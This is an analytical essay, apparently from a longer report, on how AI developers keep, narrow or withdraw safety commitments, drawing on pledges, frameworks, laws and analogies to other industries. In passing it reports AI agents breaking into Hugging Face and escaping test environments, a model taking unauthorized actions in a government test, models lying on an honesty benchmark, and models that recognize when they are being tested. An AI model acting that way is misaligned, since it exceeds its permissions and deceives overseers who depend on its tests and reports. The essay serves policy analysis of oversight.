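The share of serious failures that a company finds before outsiders do is a better measure of its safety work than the number of accidents, which can rise as models become more capable even if safety work improves. If OpenAI found six of ten failures first under the old structure and 18 of 20 under the new one, the total would have doubled, but the number outsiders found first would have fallen from four to two. This comparison works only if outsiders look equally hard in both periods. An auditor with less access finds fewer failures, which raises the company's share even if its own work hasn't improved. Judging whether the merger worked therefore also requires knowing whether METR has kept its access to OpenAI, which the dismissed researchers feared the company would cut back.

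## How written safety commitments are kept, reinterpreted or withdrawn

Written commitments are easier for outsiders to track than safety teams are, because anyone can save a copy of the text and compare it with the next version. This comparison shows which commitments a company has withdrawn, but finding the ones it has neglected requires checking the text against the company's conduct.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

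The most systematic check so far covers the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises, ranging from testing models for dangerous abilities to marking AI-generated images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

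The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%.

Companies did best on promises that also help sell a product. All 16 companies described what their models could do. Marking AI-generated content had the highest average score of the eight promises, 92%, but half of the companies passed automatically because they made no image or audio models. The other half averaged 84%.

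Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage in the article gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes average 17%.) Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority.

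A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. The companies had agreed to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. A high score doesn't show that the pledge had an effect, since companies would have advertised their models' abilities without one. The scores also describe a single date, so estimating a hazard rate would require scoring the same companies again and counting the promises that had lapsed.

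The first seven signatories scored 69% on average and the September group 45%. Six of the first seven also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which selects its members partly for safety, so the gap doesn't by itself show that early signatories were more sincere. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average. It had lost most of its staff by then, so signing early probably mattered less than having people to carry out the commitments.

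### The promise to publish a framework

The companies that signed the Seoul pledge, 16 in May 2024 and four later, were supposed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

Ten of the 12 companies on METR's list a month after that deadline were original signatories. The number of companies with a framework doesn't seem to have grown much since. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted Anthropic and 11 others in early 2026.

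For companies that made the Seoul promise, holding back a model is harder than publishing a framework, and they have found several ways to avoid doing it.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the August version included an unusually clear rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will say things that contradict its own beliefs. One week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had scored 71.9%.

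xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, replies that a coding model acts on its own more than a chatbot does, so dishonesty is arguably more dangerous there. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the context implies a lying rate just under the limit.)

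The rule was precise enough to make the breach obvious to anyone who read both documents, but it didn't stop the release. It was also lenient, since a model could lie almost half the time and still pass.

### Narrow readings at OpenAI and Google

A company can also keep a rule but decide that it doesn't cover the case at hand. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a 2023 document, focuses on a few kinds of ability that could cause severe harm, with stricter safeguards at its High and Critical levels.

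In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher interprets that rating as requiring safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. But it said it had no robust way to measure that ability. A company can always find that a rule doesn't apply yet if the rule covers only models with an ability nobody can measure well.

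The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler concluded that the text was unambiguous. No outside body had authority to decide the question before the release.

Google's case concerned what counts as a new model. Its Frontier Safety Framework requires a fresh evaluation when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. On February 12, 2026, Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that extra tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which Google had not announced. If so, Google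 may have done the tests it promised, but for seven days the public had no safety document for the model Deep Think was using.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google removed an older pledge outright. In June 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage, the company published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

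Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Under the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out any kind of application.

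The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Anyone judging it after five years would have called it durable. By 2025, the business it ruled out had become more attractive and rivals were pursuing it, though its wording was no harder to follow than before.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has rewritten its commitments more openly than any other developer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic have a matching set of safeguards ready, called an AI Safety Level. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause.

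Anthropic's revision log (2026) describes the changes to its safety policy. When the company issued the second version in October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025 it changed a footnote so that its third level of security, ASL-3, no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders.

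Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month. Evaluators had found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the time. Anthropic did what its policy required the first time a model needed the stronger safeguards, but it had narrowed the requirement days earlier.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the pledge to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments still include the ASL-3 protections. The harder measures, such as security against well-resourced states, are among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. The company also promised a public roadmap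 of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

The old pledge had always allowed exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Most of the shift from a firm promise to a conditional one had already happened by 2026.

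Version 3.0 appeared on the day Defense Secretary Hegseth met with Anthropic about its military restrictions, and some coverage linked the two. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because the person who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for a year.

### Karnofsky's and Kaplan's reasons

That person was Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of scaling policies and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies, which were supposed to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks.

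He thinks the policy worked when its goals were ambitious but achievable. Blocking requests for help with biological weapons took cooperation from many departments. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products, other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and partners who sold access to Claude had to run the same filters. Most of these people had other priorities. A public goal backed by the company's leaders gave them a reason to help.

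The next levels, by contrast, seemed to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought that models that needed this protection could well arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time except by stopping development, possibly for years. Staff could either attempt projects that would probably fail, or make small improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

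The pledge could also have biased the company's tests. A finding that a model had crossed the line would have forced a pause, so Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

He also doubted that pausing alone would help. A developer may be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can show others that the model is dangerous. Outsiders would see a pause during that period as a false alarm, and some rivals would see it as an opportunity. He didn't rule out pausing alone someday, but he couldn't specify in advance when it would be right.

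He argues more broadly that a rigid promise helps only if the people who wrote it predicted the future correctly. If they didn't, people waste effort on the wrong safeguards, satisfy only the letter of the rule, and come to resent safety work in general. He preferred to change the policy early, because abandoning it at the last moment would have taught other companies that such promises don't last once they become painful to keep.

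Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had moved slowly. It said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

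### The critics' answer

Some critics object that Anthropic let people rely on the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz's list of commitments that Anthropic abandoned includes a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cited an earlier description of these policies, under which a company would delay development if its safeguards weren't ready. The commenter found it odd to assume an unwritten exception for when rivals didn't delay. Karnofsky accepts part of this criticism, saying that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

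Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* treats the change as part of a trend and argues that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now has a robust commitment against releasing a model it considers highly dangerous. Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which no single step looks alarming (Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*).

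Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, were at first hostile to the change in Anthropic's policy but came to favor it mildly. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they argued that if the obstacle was that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. They thought it could also have made promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They feared that other companies would copy the retreat but not the risk reports.

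Karnofsky's point about biased testing is the hardest for critics to answer, because the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows the same temptation at another company. But Anthropic could have addressed the bias without removing the consequence of a bad result, by letting an outside reviewer decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. The company replies that no established organization does this kind of review. It has promised to require outside review only for much more capable models, and only when it withholds significant parts of the report from the public.

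### Whether a revisable pledge lasts longer

Karnofsky's argument implies that a pledge survives by bending. At the total yearly hazard of 0.30 used in the first example, a rigid pledge has a 22% chance of being fully in force after five years. Suppose that a flexible pledge never ends, but that the company revises it once a year and each revision removes a fifth of its strength. After five years it retains

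0.8⁵ = 0.33

or a third of its original strength. If each revision removed 30%, it would retain 17%. The two pledges do equally well on average when a revision costs about 26%.

A count of documents would show a perfect record for the flexible pledge. The average also hides a difference that matters for dangerous models. Filters at a third of their strength may still stop some attackers, while a promise to pause that has been weakened as much may never lead to a pause.

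Anthropic had revised its written safety commitments seven times by May 2026, including six times in the previous 14 months. This resembles the momentum that researchers found among carmakers and airlines. But the revisions since version 3.0 have been small, and some add constraints. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

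The ASL-3 safeguards and the pledge to pause were in the same revisable document, but only the safeguards survived, so flexibility can't explain the difference. The cascade model described earlier explains it better. By 2026 several departments had organized their work around the filters, so removing them would have forced many other changes, while nobody's daily work depended on a pause that had never happened. But cost explains the outcome equally well, because Anthropic found that it could afford the filters and expected a pause to be ruinous.

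### The pauses of August 2026

Karnofsky predicted in February 2026 that no frontier AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a written safety policy, a prediction that was soon tested.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company was applying a rule it first published in 2023 to its most valuable unreleased product.

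OpenAI announced a broader pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) also reported the pause in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI gave reasons beyond the framework, including its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. The framework therefore explains the slowdown of Astra, but probably only part of the training pause.

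Both decisions had drawbacks for OpenAI, which described great cost and delays to its research and estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. But the delay was short, and a large training run resumed on August 28, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model with stronger protections two days later, 27 days after the first warning (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)).

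Whether this refutes Karnofsky depends on what counts as significant, but it is evidence against the idea that a company will always avoid declaring a dangerous result. OpenAI declared one when doing so would set the company back, though it could expect the setback to last weeks rather than years. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. The new version will show whether OpenAI tightens or loosens a rule that has just delayed it.

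Anthropic also paused training, although it no longer had a pledge to do so. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Then, around the start of September, it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

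Two competitors slowed down in the same summer, one under a written rule and one without, so it is hard to credit the rule. Alarm about the incidents or pressure from staff could explain both pauses. More than 1,100 employees of four leading developers had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused. Adler called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A written rule could provide that predictability, as OpenAI's did for Astra.

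### The July 2026 safety index

A month before the pauses, the Future of Life Institute published a much gloomier assessment, described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, relying mainly on public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

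The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts".

The institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and in 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so it isn't a neutral judge. Several reviewers share its concerns, and a less worried panel might have given higher grades for the same conduct. Mistral, which releases its models for anyone to download and modify, objected that the index penalizes this approach, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk.

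The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' standards, because anyone can compare the texts. In its first framework, in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if the company couldn't reduce the risk. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*). Anthropic had broadened its own exception for rivals in October 2024, and it dropped its pledge in February 2026.

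The sequence resembles the decline of Japanese job guarantees, which companies abandoned faster once others had done so. It also fits the earlier prediction about crowding, that basic frameworks would last but their most burdensome clauses would disappear. But four companies that watch each other closely and face the same technical problems could have reached the same conclusion without copying anyone.

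### Climate targets that came due in 2020

Corporate climate targets have been around for longer than AI safety commitments, and many had deadlines, so researchers can check how they ended. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu identified 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 (9%) missed them, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them, so outsiders could not tell what had happened.

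Among companies that reported a result, 88% succeeded. If all the companies that reported nothing had failed, the overall success rate would be 61%. Companies were more than three times as likely to report nothing as to admit failure, so counting only broken promises would have missed most of the doubtful cases. Inflection's pledges, which nobody withdrew, are also doubtful.

The researchers found news coverage of only three of the 88 failures and no clear reaction from investors, but announcing the targets had improved the companies' press coverage and environmental ratings. If companies benefit from making promises and aren't penalized for breaking them, they have little reason to promise only what they can deliver.

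AI companies probably get away with less than companies that set climate targets. Reporters and campaigners noticed the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI within days. But a climate target has a number and a date, and the pandemic made many of the 2020 targets easier to meet by cutting emissions that year. Most AI commitments have no date, so there is no day when the company must report success or failure.

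### What separates surviving pledges from lapsed ones

The table compares six commitments by how long each lasted before a model tested it or the company withdrew it.

| Commitment | Months | Cost of keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's limit on lying | Less than 1 | Holding back a coding model | xAI released the model |
| OpenAI's misalignment safeguards | 10 | Extra safeguards or a later release | OpenAI read the rule narrowly |
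| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | 20 | Engineering work and some annoyed customers | Kept, after a narrowing |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | 29 | Possibly years of delay | Withdrawn before a test |
| OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models | 32 | About four weeks and extra computing power | Kept |
| Google's pledge on weapons | 80 | Military contracts | Withdrawn |

The cost of keeping a commitment best distinguishes the ones that were kept from the ones that weren't, though imperfectly. The two commitments that survived a test were expensive, but the companies could see roughly where the expense would end. Anthropic's pause had no visible end, and Google's pledge would have kept the company out of a growing market for as long as the pledge lasted. xAI's case doesn't fit this pattern, since the company should have been able to afford to wait for a more honest coding model. A company that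 doesn't care much about a rule may break it even when keeping it costs little.

Precise wording makes a broken commitment easier to detect but doesn't make a breach less likely. The most precise rule in the table lasted a week. Vague wording also causes problems. Researchers scoring the White House commitments traced many of their initial disagreements to vague wording, and OpenAI's defense over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on it. A precise rule is therefore most useful when someone outside the company is ready to act on a breach.

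When a named person is responsible for a safety commitment, employees know whom to ask about it and critics know whom to blame. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions about models and reviews major contracts. Karnofsky describes this person meeting regularly with many departments to keep the ASL-3 work on track. Anthropic has kept the post through every rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's Preparedness team changed leaders repeatedly, yet the company still applied its framework to Astra, so having a named person in charge seems to help but isn't essential.

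Outside checks have so far come mostly after release. The Midas Project publicized the disputes over xAI, OpenAI and Google when the models were already on sale. Anthropic now commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, which could catch a missed deadline but wouldn't assess whether a model was safe to release. A newer problem is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues note. Even a reviewer with full access might therefore confirm that a company ran every test it promised and still not know how the model behaves in use.

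A safety pledge that depends on what rivals do can survive in a written policy because it rarely applies. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving highly capable models, defined as those that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has to match them. A single careless competitor near the frontier would keep both promises from applying, however dangerous Anthropic's own model was. The promises could therefore stay in the policy for years without delaying anything. Anthropic also judges for itself where its rivals stand, often with little information about what they have built.

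## Laws, auditors and industry bodies that hold commitments in place

AI developers mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept their safety commitments. A regulator, auditor, insurer or industry association could take over part of that job, and a company that wanted to back out would then have to deal with an institution it doesn't control. Ties to such institutions help organizations survive, but their effect on the survival of safety commitments depends on what the institution requires in return.

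### Childcare centers in Toronto

Joel Baum and Christine Oliver (1991) studied childcare centers in metropolitan Toronto from 1971 to 1987. Some centers had a link to an established institution, such as a contract to care for children whose fees the city subsidized, or rooms in a church or school. These links brought income or cheap space, and also legitimacy, because parents who knew nothing about a center could assume the city or the church had looked into it.

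Linked centers were significantly less likely to fail, and their advantage grew as competition intensified. How much a link helped depended on the kind of center and on how legitimate the link seemed to outsiders. Early American magazines backed by a church or college also failed less often. Both findings have the same weakness, which is that some of the linked organizations may have been stronger from the start. A city, for example, has little reason to sign a contract with a center that looks likely to close.

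The links also changed the risk to a center of reorganizing. Haveman and David take this as evidence that ties to government and community institutions protect an organization from the harm that change usually does. Such ties could make a safety commitment less likely to survive, because a firm with a powerful partner risks less by dropping it.

A tie to a partner protects a commitment only if the partner wants the company to keep it and can notice and punish a breach. The Pentagon was a prestigious partner for Anthropic, but it used the relationship to demand that the company drop its restrictions on military use.

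### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Every operator belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants visit and grade each plant about every two years. The operators' chief executives see one another's grades in private. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so executives have a strong reason to pressure a colleague whose plant is doing badly. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

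INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant. The regulator then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". INPO seldom had to turn to the regulator, but every operator knew that it could.

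Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but its effect is hard to separate from other changes after Three Mile Island. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare with members, and the regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time.

### The chemical industry's promise

Chemical manufacturers had a similar reputation problem. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In polls, most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies hurt the reputations of the others too.

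In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded with a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste and releases but set no amounts. Members graded their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

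King and Lenox tested the program on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the emissions that plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry.

Members improved more slowly than non-members in King and Lenox's main analysis. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for permanent differences between companies, but that test had little power to detect a difference because few companies joined or left during the period. Members also polluted more than similar companies when the program began.

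Two familiar problems with voluntary programs would explain this. Companies with poor records have the most to gain from a respectable label, so they are more likely to join (adverse selection). Once they have the label, they face less pressure to improve (moral hazard). The program could then become what King and Lenox call a smoke screen, making clean and dirty companies look alike to outsiders.

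The Responsible Care study's statistical models explain only a small part of why some plants improved and others didn't, and members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members in the early years. The program may also have helped in ways other than cutting emissions, such as preventing accidents. But the study is stronger than the evidence for INPO because it has a comparison group. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so without that group a member could have cited its own falling emissions as proof that the program worked, even though companies outside it were doing at least as well.

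The industry later replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002).

### Which of the two AI resembles

Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few and share a reputation. But an AI developer that delays a model might lose customers to a rival. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s didn't face that risk when they shut a reactor for repairs, because they were regulated utilities with their own territories.

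The Frontier Model Forum is more like the chemical manufacturers' association than like INPO. Its safety requirement for new members should reduce adverse selection, but it does less about moral hazard because the Forum doesn't inspect and grade its members as INPO does.

King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. Outsiders in AI are poorly informed. King and Lenox could study the chemical industry only because federal law made every sizable plant publish its emissions, and AI developers publish nothing as easy to compare. California now collects reports of serious AI incidents, but the summaries it has to publish will be anonymous, so outsiders won't be able to use them to compare companies.

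### How a law keeps an office open

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't specify how employers should prevent it, so they were unsure what would count as compliance. Haveman and David summarize research by Lauren Edelman, Frank Dobbin and others, which found that employers tried out new rules and departments until court rulings indicated that formal, merit-based procedures for hiring and promotion would be enough. Those procedures then spread widely.

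Personnel managers and labor lawyers helped equal-opportunity offices spread. The law was vague, so employers needed these specialists to interpret it, and the specialists favored interpretations that made their own work more important. Once a company had an equal-opportunity office, its staff had careers to protect, and closing it would have looked bad in court. Edelman also found that employers adopted several such procedures even when they faced no formal legal penalty for lacking them. A weak law can therefore keep an office open if it changes what people expect of a respectable company.

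A company can keep the office open without changing what happens to employees. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared the diversity programs of 708 American workplaces with the makeup of their management between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training and evaluations of managers were the least effective at increasing the share of women and Black men in management. Companies did better when they made a particular person or committee responsible for the result, and their other programs were also more effective when they did so.

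Later research by Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Meyer and Rowan had seen the same ambiguity in No Smoking signs. These have legal standing and are also meant to stop people from smoking, but they can stay up for decades even if people keep smoking.

A safety team that the law requires should likewise last longer than one that depends on an executive's goodwill. But regulators and auditors may accept the team's existence as proof that the company is careful. The diversity research suggests asking who is responsible for a safety outcome and whether that outcome has improved.

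### What companies can no longer drop

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. California was the first American state to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the narrower SB 53 followed in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "very light-touch" in its analysis. Late amendments had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally confidential. The confidentiality matters because models can cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

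New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the duties in all three states, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains what Illinois added. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models create. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

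The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to do under it.

| Rule | Takes effect | What a company can't drop at will | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A public safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Its danger thresholds and its response when a model reaches them |
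| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A public safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Most of the framework's content |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties like California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Most of the framework's content |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Testing for and reducing serious risks, access for the Commission | Its methods and the level of risk it accepts, if the Commission agrees |
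| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing by law, though it has promised a safety team and an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | How much power and money the team gets |

SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, so ignoring its own rules can now be illegal. If it makes an important change, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore works mainly against decoupling and silent withdrawal, and a company can still weaken its framework openly.

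This kind of law has a precedent in the chemical industry. Coglianese and Nash (2006) describe a section of the American Clean Air Act that requires companies to list their hazardous chemicals, consider how a catastrophe might happen, and write and carry out a plan to prevent one. They note that it has much in common with Responsible Care. But every company that handles enough of the chemicals must take part, so poor performers can't use membership to look better than other companies. Mandatory frameworks solve the adverse selection problem in the same way, but companies are still tempted to write an easy plan.

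The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, at the same pace, that would be around $2 billion, or about 2,000 times California's maximum. Edelman's findings suggest that the small fines may still have some effect, since a company that sells to banks and governments doesn't want a state attorney general to call it a lawbreaker. But the fines would hardly outweigh the cost of holding back a major model for a month.

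Europe may soon provide the first serious test of whether laws can hold safety commitments in place. On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing.

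European law also leaves much of the drafting to companies. They can comply by following a Code of Practice, under which they write their own safety and security frameworks. METR (2025) published an example of such a framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code. It provides sample language and leaves some sections blank for the company to fill in.

Under the White House accord, companies are supposed to hire auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027. An auditor who starts on time will have only the company's own rules to audit against. The voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 are a discouraging precedent, since the average signatory could show public evidence for only about half of what it had agreed to.

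### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while it was still a bill, saying it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one (Anthropic, 2025). On December 19, 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying, according to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025).

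To comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, although it could have submitted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which then still contained the pledge to pause. Anthropic said the scaling policy would remain its voluntary statement of best practice and might go further than the law.

Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the scaling policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Only the company's vague promises are legally binding, not its detailed ones. Gallagher sees this as a way of minimizing what the law could enforce, and expects other companies to follow if the one most concerned with safety treats the law this way.

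Anthropic defends SB 53 by arguing that it secures something valuable even if it isn't strict. In a passage Wu quotes, the company wrote that under the law, commitments to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly later". The policy analyst Dean Ball even considers the law's lack of detail an advantage, because AI is changing too fast for legislators to know what good practice will look like.

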